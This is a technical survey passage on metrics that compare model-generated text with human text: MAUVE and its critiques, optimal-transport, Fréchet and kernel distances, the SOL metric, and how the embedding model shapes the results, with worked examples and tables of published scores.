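MAUVE combines a new divergence, the area under the curve, with a way of replacing texts with clusters. Pimentel and colleagues tested which of the two accounts for its success. They took the same eight GPT-2 settings and human ratings, and calculated five divergences: KL in each direction, an exponentiated KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and MAUVE's area. They calculated each one over 500 clusters and again over whole texts, whose probabilities they estimated with simple models that predict each word from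 the previous four.

All five divergences agreed better with the raters when computed over clusters than over whole texts. Among the cluster versions, KL(Q || P) and Jensen–Shannon did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve, so the curve seems to add little. Anyone who prefers a quantity in nats can calculate KL from the same counts after adding a small amount to each to remove the zeros.

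Pimentel and colleagues also tested whether the clusters approximate the distribution over texts, as the original account of MAUVE supposed. They took texts generated by GPT-2 and compared the true probability of each text with the probability of its cluster. The correlation was negative for all four sizes of GPT-2, whereas the simple word-prediction models gave strong positive correlations. A negative correlation is possible because a cluster can be large by containing many different texts that are each very improbable. It means that a KL over clusters, though still a valid lower bound on the KL over texts, is probably a poor estimate of it. In their words, MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons". They also found that some surface features, such as whether a text contains any articles, have little effect on which cluster a text falls into, which might be an advantage when all the models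 being compared already write grammatically.

Pillutla and colleagues dispute part of this explanation in the follow-up. The cluster version used embeddings and k-means, and the whole-text version used neither, so comparing them could not separate the effect of embeddings from that of clustering. To do so, they kept the embeddings and replaced the clustering with four other methods. Each estimates the ratio P(x)/Q(x) near a given text, or the densities P(x) and Q(x) themselves, and then builds the same curve.

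The nearest-neighbour method counts the human and model texts among those closest to x in the pooled sample. If 15 of the 20 nearest are human and the samples are of equal size, the estimated ratio is 3. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every embedding and compares the total height of the human and model bumps at x. A third method trains a simple classifier to distinguish human embeddings from model embeddings. If it gives x an 80% chance of being human, the estimated ratio is 4. The last method fits a multidimensional normal distribution to each set of embeddings and compares the two.

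With well-chosen settings, all four ranked the GPT-2 outputs much as k-means did, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 1. Their worst-case correlation with the human-likeness ratings was at least 0.857, the same as for k-means. But they were harder to use. The nearest-neighbour, kernel and normal-distribution methods worked only after the embeddings were reduced from over a thousand dimensions to a few dozen or fewer, and the normal-distribution method deteriorated sharply at 100 dimensions. The classifier ranked text sampled ancestrally from the medium model above text from the small one, although human raters preferred the small model's text. Pillutla and colleagues still recommend k-means, mainly because it takes little computation and needs little tuning.

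Removing the embeddings had a much larger effect. When Pillutla and colleagues calculated the curve directly from the models' token probabilities, its worst-case correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.371. They conclude that the embedding matters most and the clustering is a convenience. That is plausible, but this was a somewhat unfair test of token probabilities because it used GPT-2 XL's probabilities in place of human ones. Ancestral sampling from GPT-2 XL then matches "human" text perfectly by construction, however people rate it. The low correlation may partly reflect how poorly GPT-2 XL represents human writing.

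The two groups agree about the curve. In the follow-up, replacing KL with other divergences of the same general family, or the area under the curve with simpler summaries, left the rankings unchanged. The groups disagree only about how much k-means contributes, and the four alternative methods are strong evidence that it contributes little.

### Stable rankings, unstable scores

Pillutla and colleagues described MAUVE as robust to the number of clusters, k. When they varied k from 100 to 5,000, the ranking of the models correlated at 0.99 or 1 with the ranking at k = 500. Kornhardt and colleagues, however, called the score unstable. They compared up to 25,000 texts from a single model with human text and found that the score depended on both the number of texts and the number of clusters. They also compared two separate samples of human text, which should score 1, but some combinations of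 sample size and cluster count gave scores below 0.8.

Both findings are correct, because one is about the ranking of the models and the other is about the scores themselves. The 2021 paper had already reported in its appendix that every model scored close to 1 with fewer than 100 clusters and close to 0 with more than 2,000. The ranking stayed the same because all the models' scores rose or fell together.

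Using few clusters raises the score because it hides real differences between the human and model texts. Using many lowers the score because each cluster then holds only a few texts, so the human and model counts differ by chance.

The size of the second effect is easy to estimate. Suppose both samples contain n texts from exactly the same source. In a cluster with true share p, the difference between the two observed shares has a variance of about 2p/n. At the equal mixture, each KL is roughly the sum over clusters of the squared difference divided by 8p. Each cluster therefore contributes 1/(4n) on average, and

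KL from chance alone ≈ k/(4n).

With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts per side, this is 0.025 nats, and the area under the resulting curve is about 0.97. Kornhardt and colleagues measured between 0.962 and 0.973 when they compared two sets of human web text at this sample size. The highest score a model is likely to get in this setup is therefore about 0.97, so a score of 0.94 is about 0.03 below the practical maximum.

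The same formula explains the drift. Researchers often set k to a tenth of the number of texts, which keeps k/(4n) constant. As the sample grows, the chance effect stays the same but the finer clusters reveal more of the real differences, so a model's score falls. The score for two human samples doesn't change, because there are no real differences between them. If k is fixed instead, the chance effect shrinks as the sample grows, and the score for two human samples rises towards 1. Kornhardt and colleagues observed all three patterns.

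No choice of k removes both the error from sampling and the error from merging texts into clusters. In the follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues prove bounds on these errors for a close relative of MAUVE. The sampling error grows roughly with √(k/n), and the merging error shrinks with 1/k if the clusters are the best possible. Balancing the two gives a k proportional to the cube root of n, which is about 17 for 5,000 texts if one ignores the unknown constant. But k-means need not find the best possible clusters, and so few clusters would have made all the models in the 2021 experiments look alike. The usual k of 500 is a practical compromise. The follow-up also adds half a text to every count, a standard correction for clusters that are empty in a small sample.

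The table shows three published sets of scores for GPT-2 XL continuing web articles. The first two use the same texts with and without the added half, and the third comes from Kornhardt and colleagues, who limited the texts to 256 tokens.

| Sampling rule | 2021 | 2023, with half a text added | 2026, shorter texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.070 |
| Ancestral | 0.882 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
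| Nucleus | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The order is the same in every column, but ancestral sampling in the last column scores higher than nucleus sampling in the first. A reader who took these two scores from different papers would wrongly conclude that ancestral sampling is better. MAUVE scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same sample size, number of clusters, embedding, text length and human reference.

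MAUVE's rankings are least reliable when scores are close. The settings in the 2021 tests scored from 0.008 to 0.940, and it takes a large disturbance to reorder scores that far apart. But with nucleus sampling, the two largest GPT-2 models scored 0.936 and 0.940, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.006 between runs, so the test did not really separate them. The order can also depend on the task. When Kornhardt and colleagues had GPT-2 XL write without a prompt, ancestral sampling scored 0.883 and nucleus sampling 0.874, reversing the order in the table by a margin not much larger than the noise. Two successive versions of a modern chatbot would probably differ by less than most of the GPT-2 settings did, so their ranking would be less reliable.

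### Current use

By 2023, researchers were using MAUVE to choose sampling rules and to compare methods for controlling a model's output or protecting the privacy of its training data. More recently, they have used it to evaluate diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine the whole text over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. Most of these models provide no exact probability for a finished text, so researchers cannot compute ordinary perplexity or a KL divergence and need a measure that works from samples alone.

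Generative perplexity is still the common choice, usually reported with a measure of token variety within each text. Kornhardt and colleagues showed its weakness by gradually replacing 3,000 different human texts with copies of a single one. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, and token variety within each text barely changed. They call MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, the most popular alternative. They also propose their own, a Wasserstein distance called SOL.

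In their tests of ELF, a diffusion model, most of the apparent gap in quality between two versions came from how their texts ended. The versions' MAUVE scores differed by 0.168. When Kornhardt and colleagues deleted the last eight tokens of every text, human and generated, out of as many as 1,024, the difference fell to 0.024, while the score for human text against human text hardly changed. The standard embedding comes from the last token, which makes the score sensitive to endings, and more than half of the larger version's texts ended with a full stop before the cut.

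## Wasserstein, Fréchet and kernel distances between sets of embeddings

MAUVE uses embeddings to form its clusters, but its score depends only on how many texts each cluster contains. If 5% of a model's texts move from one cluster to another, the score is the same whether the two clusters are close together or far apart in the embedding space. Wasserstein, Fréchet and kernel distances are computed from the positions of the embeddings, without clustering.

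### Transport plans

Peyré and Cuturi (2018) explain the Wasserstein distance in *Computational Optimal Transport* using the example of warehouses that hold a raw material and factories that need it. Moving one unit from warehouse i to factory j has a fixed price. A transport plan is a table whose entry π_ij is the amount moved from i to j. No entry can be negative, each row must add up to what the warehouse holds, and each column must add up to what the factory needs. The best plan has the lowest total price.

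To compare texts, let each of n human texts hold 1/n of the probability and each of m model texts need 1/m. The price of a move is the ground distance d between the two embeddings, raised to a power p:

W_p(P, Q) = [ min Σ π_ij · d(x_i, y_j)^p ]^(1/p),

where the minimum runs over all valid plans. The medicine example used p = 1. With p = 2, long moves count for more. When the two samples are the same size, some best plan simply pairs each human text with one model text, so a researcher can look up the pairs that lie furthest apart and read them.

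If d is a true distance, so is W_p. It is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality. Unlike KL, it therefore guarantees that a policy's distance from human text is at most its distance from the reference model plus the reference model's distance from human text.

When each text is a single number, sorting is enough to find the best plan. Suppose three human texts have the values 5, 0 and 3, and three model texts have 1, 6 and 3. Sorting gives 0, 3, 5 and 1, 3, 6. Pairing these in order gives gaps of 1, 0 and 1, so W₁, the average gap, is 2/3. No other pairing has a smaller average, because putting two out-of-order pairs in order never increases their total gap. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the method to samples of different sizes n and m, where finding the plan takes only n + m further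 steps after sorting.

### Smoothing the plan

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and there is no way to sort them. With 5,000 texts on each side, the plan has 25 million entries, and the time an exact solution takes grows roughly with the cube of the sample size. Sinkhorn's method makes the problem easier by favouring plans that spread probability over many pairs. It minimises

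Σ π_ij · C_ij + ε · Σ π_ij · (ln π_ij − 1),

where C_ij is the price of a move and ε sets the amount of smoothing. The solution is easy to compute. Start with a table whose entries are e^(−C_ij/ε), rescale each row to its correct total, then each column, and repeat until both sets of totals are right.

Smoothing also makes the distance less accurate. Suppose two identical samples each have one text at 0 and one at 1, and the transport cost is the squared distance. The exact plan moves nothing, so its cost is 0. With ε = 0.5, the smoothed plan moves 12% of the probability to the wrong point, so its cost is 0.12. With ε = 0.1, the cost is below 0.0001, but a smaller ε needs more rounds of rescaling. Two Sinkhorn distances are therefore comparable only if they use the same ε.

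Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used a Sinkhorn distance with p = 2 to compare human and generated biographies. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the first 5 to 50 tokens of professional biographies to complete, then embedded the human and generated continuations with a separate model. The generated text was closest to the human text at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, and further away at 1.2, where sampling is more random. Showing the model three complete biographies and asking for a new one gave larger distances than having it continue a real opening, as expected, since a real opening already determines much of what follows.

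For their main experiment they chose 30-token openings and a temperature of 0.9, partly because these settings gave a small distance. They then trained the model on its own biographies for five rounds, generating new ones each time. Although the distance was small at the start, the typical gap between men and women in how often the model picked the right profession from a biography rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points.

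### Slicing along random directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to sorting. Each text's embedding is projected onto a random direction, which turns each corpus into a list of numbers. The Wasserstein distance along that direction can then be computed by sorting both lists and comparing them in order. The sliced distance is the square root of the average squared distance over many random directions.

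Slicing makes distances smaller. If every text's embedding moves by the same vector of length 1 in d dimensions, the average squared movement along a random direction is only 1/d. For the 1,280-dimensional vectors of GPT-2 Large, the sliced distance is then about 1/36 of the full one. Multiplying by √d corrects for this and leaves rankings within one embedding unchanged.

### The Fréchet distance

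The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

F(P, Q) = |μ_P − μ_Q|² + tr[ Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2) ],

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. This is the squared W₂ between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. In one dimension it reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is the dominant way to evaluate image generators, and the text version usually takes its embeddings from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

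The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. Suppose human texts have the values −1 and +1 equally often, while model texts have the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0, even though no model text has the same value as any human text. W₁ is 1, because all the probability must move by exactly 1 to turn one distribution into the other. If the scale ran from excessive caution to recklessness, the Fréchet distance would be 0 even though one model text in eight was twice as reckless as any human text.

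The Fréchet distance has the advantage of separating a shift in the average from a change in spread. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used its square root to compare 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed each set of answers in a ten-dimensional space of values, such as power and tradition. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. The shift in means accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of any national group.

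With only ten dimensions, the covariances are easy to estimate. But the study sorted people into five distinct types of value profile, which suggests that a single normal distribution describes them poorly. The Fréchet distance could be small even if a model represented some of these types well and others poorly, as long as the means and covariances matched.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is

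k(x, y) = exp[ −|x − y|² / (2σ²) ],

which is 1 when the embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. With x and x′ standing for independent human texts, and y and y′ for independent model texts,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

If the two distributions are the same, human texts resemble model texts as much as they resemble one another, and the terms cancel. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define the same quantity as the largest difference between a function's average over human texts and its average over model texts, across a certain class of smooth functions. W₁ has the same form but uses Lipschitz functions.

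At any point t, the function that produces the largest difference is proportional to the average similarity of t to human texts minus its average similarity to model texts. Where the function is strongly negative, the model produces more text of that kind than people do, so a researcher looking for hazards can start by reading the model's texts there.

To estimate MMD² from n human and m model texts without bias, leave out each text's similarity to itself:

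MMD²ᵤ = Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) / [n(n − 1)] + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) / [m(m − 1)] − 2 · Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j) / (nm).

The estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the true value is near zero. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) also describes a simpler estimator that keeps the self-comparisons. That estimator is never negative, but it is too high on average.

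The kernel's width, σ, determines which differences MMD can detect. If σ is much smaller than the usual distance between texts, nearly every pair scores close to 0 and contributes almost nothing to the estimate. If σ is very large, MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by σ², so it measures only the difference in means. In the example where the Fréchet distance failed, MMD² is 0.148 with σ = 1 but less than 10⁻⁷ with σ = 10. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of texts. This avoids both extremes, but it fits σ to the typical difference between texts, and a small cluster of dangerous answers may differ from its neighbours on a much finer scale.

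The choice of kernel also affects which differences the MMD can detect. With a Gaussian kernel of any width, the exact MMD is zero only if the distributions of embeddings are identical. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. The Fréchet distance has the same limitation.

### Sample size and dimension

All these measures are less accurate when samples are small, but high dimensions affect some more than others. The error of the exact Wasserstein distance between sets of n texts typically shrinks as n^(−1/d) when the embedding dimension d is above 2, so halving it takes about 2^d times as many texts, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Sinkhorn distances reduce this problem by smoothing. With the smoothing strength ε fixed, their error falls as 1/√n, though the multiplying factor grows quickly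 as ε shrinks.

The rate for sliced distances does not depend on dimension. For vectors of bounded length, Kornhardt and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). Halving the error could therefore take 16 times as many texts, and some distributions do converge this slowly. For example, if the values are −1 and +1 with equal probability, a sample will rarely split exactly in half, and the few surplus texts must be moved the whole distance between the two points.

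The Fréchet distance requires an estimate of every entry in the covariance matrix. For GPT-2 Large's vectors, that means 819,840 estimates, and their combined errors make the distance too high. For MMD with a bounded kernel, Gretton and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, regardless of the dimension.

MMD's rate is less reassuring in high dimensions, because MMD itself shrinks as the dimension grows. One example is a pair of normal distributions with variance 1 in every coordinate and means a distance of 1 apart, with σ close to the typical distance between points. Going from 10 to 1,000 dimensions cuts the true MMD² about a hundredfold, from 0.028 to 0.0003, but the random variation in its estimate falls only about tenfold, so the same shift becomes harder to detect.

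The next table compares the measures in 100 dimensions, with 5,000 texts in each sample. The middle column shows roughly the value each measure gives when both samples come from the same normal distribution, so the true value is 0. The last column shows the true value after a shift of length 1.

| Measure | Same distribution, 5,000 texts a side | True value after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact W₂ | over 10 | 1 |
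| Square root of Fréchet | 1.0 | 1 |
| Sliced W₂ | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| MMD with self-comparisons, σ = 14.1 | 0.013 | 0.055 |

Chance alone produces an exact W₂ ten times as large as the effect of the shift, because even the closest points in two random samples are far apart in 100 dimensions. With sliced W₂ and MMD, the effect of the shift is clearly larger than the chance value. The problem is smaller for real embeddings, because their coordinates are correlated and the texts occupy fewer dimensions than the vectors have. Even so, a Wasserstein or Fréchet distance between model and human text means little unless it is compared with the same distance between two human samples.

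### SOL: comparing clouds of tokens

Each measure so far represents a text by one vector. MAUVE usually uses the last token's vector, which makes its score sensitive to how texts end. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens avoids that but loses how they are spread around the average. SOL (sliced optimal transport for language), which Kornhardt and colleagues introduced in October 2026, keeps every token's vector. A text of 1,024 tokens becomes a cloud of 1,024 points, and a corpus becomes a collection of clouds.

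The calculation slices twice:

1. A fixed language model, the encoder, reads each text and produces a vector at every token.
2. Choose a random direction and record how far along it each token lies. Sort these numbers within each text.
3. Divide each sorted list into 64 equal parts and average within each part, so that texts of different lengths become comparable.
4. Draw a random smooth curve with 64 values. Multiply it by the text's 64 averages, value by value, and take the mean. Each text is now a single number.
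5. Sort the human numbers and the model numbers, pair them in order, and average the squared differences.
6. Repeat for every combination of 1,024 directions and 1,024 curves. Average the results, multiply by the dimension of the vectors, and take the square root.

The random curves detect differences that averaging would lose. For example, if one text has two tokens at 1 and 3 along some direction and another has both tokens at 2, both texts average 2. A curve with the values 1 and −1 gives (1 − 3)/2 = −1 for the first text and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for the second. With only flat curves, SOL would reduce to a sliced distance between the texts' average vectors.

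The sorting is fast. For 5,000 texts in each set, steps 2 to 6 take about one second on a consumer graphics card, while computing the vectors with GPT-2 Large takes 71 seconds.

SOL is a true metric if the encoder never gives two different texts the same last-token vector. Exact SOL between two finite collections is then zero only if they contain the same texts in the same proportions. Earlier work proved that this assumption almost always holds for language models that read from left to right, and found no exceptions in large collections of prompts. The guarantee doesn't extend to estimates of SOL from a limited number of directions and curves. The proof also requires each vector to depend only on the text up to that token, so it does not cover Dream, the encoder Kornhardt and colleagues recommend, where every vector depends on the whole text.

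Even where the guarantee holds, it matters little for safety, because an encoder could give every text its own vector and still put a safe answer a millionth away from its dangerous opposite. As with the Lipschitz bound, the important quantity is how far apart the embedding places the two answers.

### How SOL performed

Kornhardt and colleagues damaged human web texts by shuffling a growing share of their words or inserting a meaningless marker between them. SOL rose with the amount of damage for all four language models they used as encoders. With 1% of the words shuffled and GPT-2 Large as the encoder, squared SOL was 1.46 times its value for undamaged text. MAUVE fell only from 0.9702 to 0.9701 with 1% of the words shuffled, but dropped to 0.36 with 20% shuffled.

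A comparison with a sliced distance between average vectors also tested whether keeping the whole cloud of vectors was worthwhile. Shuffling selected words raised SOL to 15.8 times its value on undamaged text and the simpler distance to 10.7 times. Reordering sentences raised them to 2.6 and 2.1 times. SOL responded more strongly than the simpler distance to nine of the ten kinds of damage, all except duplicating some text and deleting other text. These tests show that SOL detects disordered text, which current chatbots rarely write. None of the ten changes turned sound advice into dangerous advice, so the tests don't show whether SOL would detect that.

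The tests of variety are closer to a realistic failure. SOL rose sharply when copies of one text replaced a varied sample, a test that generative perplexity had failed. In another test, the human reference was half world news and half sport. Kornhardt and colleagues gradually removed the sport from a second sample, or gradually added business and technology articles to it. SOL increased at every step in both cases, even at the first step, where the new topics made up only 0.5% of the articles. This shows that SOL can put small changes in the right order, but not that it would detect a 0.5% difference between two independently collected samples.

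Lowering a model's temperature can also make its text more predictable but less like human writing, which improves perplexity and worsens SOL. For one diffusion model, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 improved generative perplexity from 16.9 to 3.2 but raised SOL with the Dream encoder from 18.9 to 57.6.

Kornhardt and colleagues compared SOL with the human ratings of eight GPT-2 settings from the original MAUVE study. The table again gives the stricter, worst-case rank correlations. The raters saw at most 256 tokens, so the comparison on shorter texts is fairer.

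| Question to the raters | MAUVE, 1,024 tokens | SOL, 1,024 tokens | MAUVE, 256 tokens | SOL, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more human-like? | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| Which is more interesting? | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.762 |
| Which is more sensible? | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.833 | 0.929 |

MAUVE and SOL both use GPT-2 Large here. SOL has the higher correlation in every row, but the margins are small given that there are only eight settings. Swapping two neighbouring settings would produce the difference between 0.857 and 0.881. With Dream as the encoder, SOL's correlations on the shorter texts rose to 0.976, 0.857 and 0.976, so in some comparisons changing the encoder helped about as much as replacing MAUVE with SOL.

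### A few texts far from the rest

Dangerous outputs may be rare and unlike anything people write, so it matters how each measure treats a small group of distant texts. Suppose human texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 along a single axis. The model's texts follow the same distribution, except that 0.1% of them, or 5 in 5,000, lie at a single point a distance D from the human average.

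| Measure | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| W₂ | 0.21 | 3.1 | 31.5 |
| Square root of Fréchet | 0.05 | 2.3 | 30.6 |
| MMD, σ = 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |

When a small group of texts lies far from the rest, W₁ grows in proportion to both the group's size and its distance. W₂ squares the distances, so five distant texts can outweigh the other 4,995. Sliced W₂ with the √d correction behaves in much the same way, as does a Sinkhorn distance with p = 2 and little smoothing. The Fréchet distance also rises sharply when the group is very distant, because the group increases the variance, but five extreme texts and a slight widening of the whole distribution can produce the same value. MMD stops growing once the group is a few kernel widths away, because kernel similarity can't fall below zero.

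None of these distances is right for every purpose. Five garbled texts might lie much further from the other texts than five sets of working instructions for a weapon, and W₂ would then mostly measure the garbling. MMD is less vulnerable to such outliers, but it gives a rare group almost no weight, however far that group lies from the other texts. Many embedding models also scale every vector to length 1, so no two texts can be more than 2 apart. A group that makes up 0.1% of the model's texts can then add at most 0.002 to W₁, no matter how dangerous those texts are.

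## How the choice of embedding changes the answer

These distances miss any difference between model and human text that the embedding leaves out, and they understate any difference that the embedding makes small, so changing the embedding can change the result. When Kornhardt and colleagues looked for the sampling temperature that brought GPT-2 Large's text closest to human text, SOL was lowest at 1.0 with two encoders and at 0.9 with two others.

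### From token states to one vector

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers get one vector for the whole text by taking the last token's hidden state, averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, or using an encoder trained to give similar texts similar vectors.

In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, each token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last state can reflect the whole text. But GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token from that state, and nearby words usually help most with that. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to another token's state. In GPT-2 Large, most of the weight fell on recent tokens. In RoBERTa, which reads in both directions and learns by filling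 in hidden words, much of the weight fell on particular tokens regardless of their position.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how much information is lost when averaging discards the spread of the token states. For each pair of texts, they multiplied the closeness of the two averages by the difference between the two spreads. The result is near 1 when averaging hides a large difference and 0 when it hides none. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean was 0.396 for BERT but only 0.018 for GTE and 0.029 for E5, two sentence encoders built on BERT. The token states of a single text lie close together in such encoders, so there is little spread to lose. One encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, did worse than the model it was built on, at 0.313 against 0.242. The low values for GTE and E5 are reassuring about ordinary pairs of texts, but they may not carry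 over to a safe reply and a dangerous one that differ in a single word, because two random Wikipedia articles differ in almost everything.

Trained sentence encoders usually learn from matched texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. This contrastive training pulls the vectors of matched texts together and pushes those of unmatched texts apart, so the encoder learns to keep whatever information helps with matching. When someone searches for whether two medicines are safe together, a page that answers yes and a page that answers no are both good matches, so training for search does little to separate their vectors.

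### Damaged text

He et al. took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, used half as the human reference, damaged the other half and checked whether the MAUVE score fell. In one test they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones. They ran MAUVE with GPT-2 Large, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model trained to spot tokens that another model has swapped in.

| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 Large | With RoBERTa | With ELECTRA |
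|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

With GPT-2 Large, the usual choice, ten tokens of gibberish lower the score by about 1% at the start of a text and by 99% at the end. With RoBERTa and ELECTRA, gibberish lowers the score wherever it appears, but the scores are already so low that they can't fall much further if the text gets worse.

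The last-token vector causes the fault, not MAUVE's clustering. Kornhardt and colleagues repeated the test using sliced Wasserstein distance, which involves no clustering, between GPT-2's last-token vectors. The distance was 0.97 for undamaged text, 2.55 with random tokens at the start and 23.92 with them at the end.

Keeping every token's state, as SOL does, reverses the bias in left-to-right models, because an early error affects all the states after it. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the tokens within the first or last 5% of each text:

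| Encoder used for SOL | Rise in SOL after shuffling at the start | Rise after shuffling at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52% | 1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 112% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 135% | 5% |
| Dream-7B | 80% | 85% |

Only Dream, which reads in both directions, responded about equally to damage at the start and at the end. Kornhardt and colleagues also tried giving OLMo each text twice in a row and using only the states from the second copy, which can reflect the entire text. Damage at the end then raised SOL about twice as much as damage at the start. The repetition also raised the temperature that looked best for GPT-2 Large's text from 0.9 to 1.3, which makes sampling more random than people would expect good text to need.

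MAUVE with GPT-2 showed another weakness when He and colleagues cut the ends off texts. Its score fell at the first level of truncation, then barely changed as they removed more. With RoBERTa, the score kept falling. Both versions failed a test in which the researchers scrambled the order of events by swapping all the sentences in a paragraph except the last. MAUVE with ELECTRA passed. It also agreed best with the human ratings of GPT-2 text from the original MAUVE study, with a rank correlation of 0.976 for how human-like the text seemed, against 0.952 with GPT-2. However, it penalised missing articles and prepositions more heavily than other measures did.

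Averaged vectors avoid the bias towards endings, but MAUVE then reaches its minimum sooner. Kornhardt and colleagues' tests with meaningless markers and shuffled words gave these MAUVE scores:

| Amount of damage | Marker, last token | Marker, average | Shuffling, last token | Shuffling, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
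| 20% | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With averaged vectors, a text with markers in 10% of the gaps between words scores almost as badly as one with markers in all of them. Shuffling takes somewhat more damage to reach the same low score. At that score, the human and damaged texts fall into largely separate clusters, and MAUVE cannot measure how much further apart they move.

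Pimentel and colleagues damaged human web articles and compared them with 2,500 undamaged ones. With every "a", "an" and "the" removed, the text still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's did on all the cluster-based divergences. Cutting the articles to a third of their length raised the divergences more than removing those words did, although a shortened text can still read naturally.

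They also tested what the clusters separate, by labelling each cluster with its most common category and using that label to classify new texts. Clusters built on general web text predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but predicted topic and author poorly. Clusters built on texts chosen to differ in topic or author did much better at this. The embeddings therefore contained information about topic and author, but k-means had grouped the web text by other features. For safety, this suggests building the clusters on a sample with plenty of both harmful and harmless replies, because clusters built on ordinary text might not separate the two.

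### Edits that reverse the meaning

Current chatbots rarely produce scrambled text, so a more relevant test is whether an encoder separates a statement from its opposite. Most such tests use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s).

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested ten encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Cao used a tool to negate the first sentence in each pair, then checked whether the original was closer to the second sentence or to the negation. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". All nine encoders reported for this pair placed the negation at least as close to the original as the second sentence was. For example, gte-base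 gave the second sentence a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

Among the pairs people had rated most similar, the encoders correctly placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases. In the next group, rated roughly similar, they placed the negation closer in 52% of cases.

These errors carry over to distances between distributions. Suppose people always write the original sentence, one model always writes the paraphrase, and another always writes the negation. With gte-base, the Wasserstein distance from human text is 0.60 for the paraphrasing model and 0.35 for the negating model.

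In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on a broader set of edits, across more than 275 languages. They gave each encoder a sentence in one language and two English versions, a correct translation and a copy of it with one change of meaning. The change could be a negation, a swap of who did what to whom, an opposite ("good" for "bad"), or a more general word ("bird" for "penguin"). The encoder passed if it placed the correct translation closer to the original sentence, which would happen half the time by chance. LaBSE, an encoder trained to find translations, passed an average of 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 69% for the smallest model in the Qwen3-Embedding family. These averages include many languages with little training data, so they probably understate performance in English.

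Negation was the easiest of the four edits in Michail and colleagues' tests, which seems to conflict with Cao's results. The results probably differ because the competing sentences were different. In *ALEE*, the correct translation and its negation had similar wording, so an encoder could pass with even a small response to "not". In Cao's test, the encoder had to treat "not" as a bigger change than several harmless changes of wording, and it often didn't. A distance between model and human text has to pass Cao's harder test, because models change their wording all the time.

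Encoders are sensitive to harmless rewriting. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) used language models to paraphrase or restyle the texts in 19 English datasets. The average score of three encoders was 70.5 on the original texts and fell by about 2 to 6 points on the rewritten ones.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compared 20 models on different kinds of negation. Encoders that give each text a single vector did poorly, except for Sentence-T5. Most models that read both texts together did well, as did those that keep a vector for every token and match the tokens afterwards. However, a model that reads both texts together gives no vector for a single text, so it must run on every pair. Comparing 5,000 human texts with 5,000 model texts would take 25 million runs, compared with 10,000 for an encoder.

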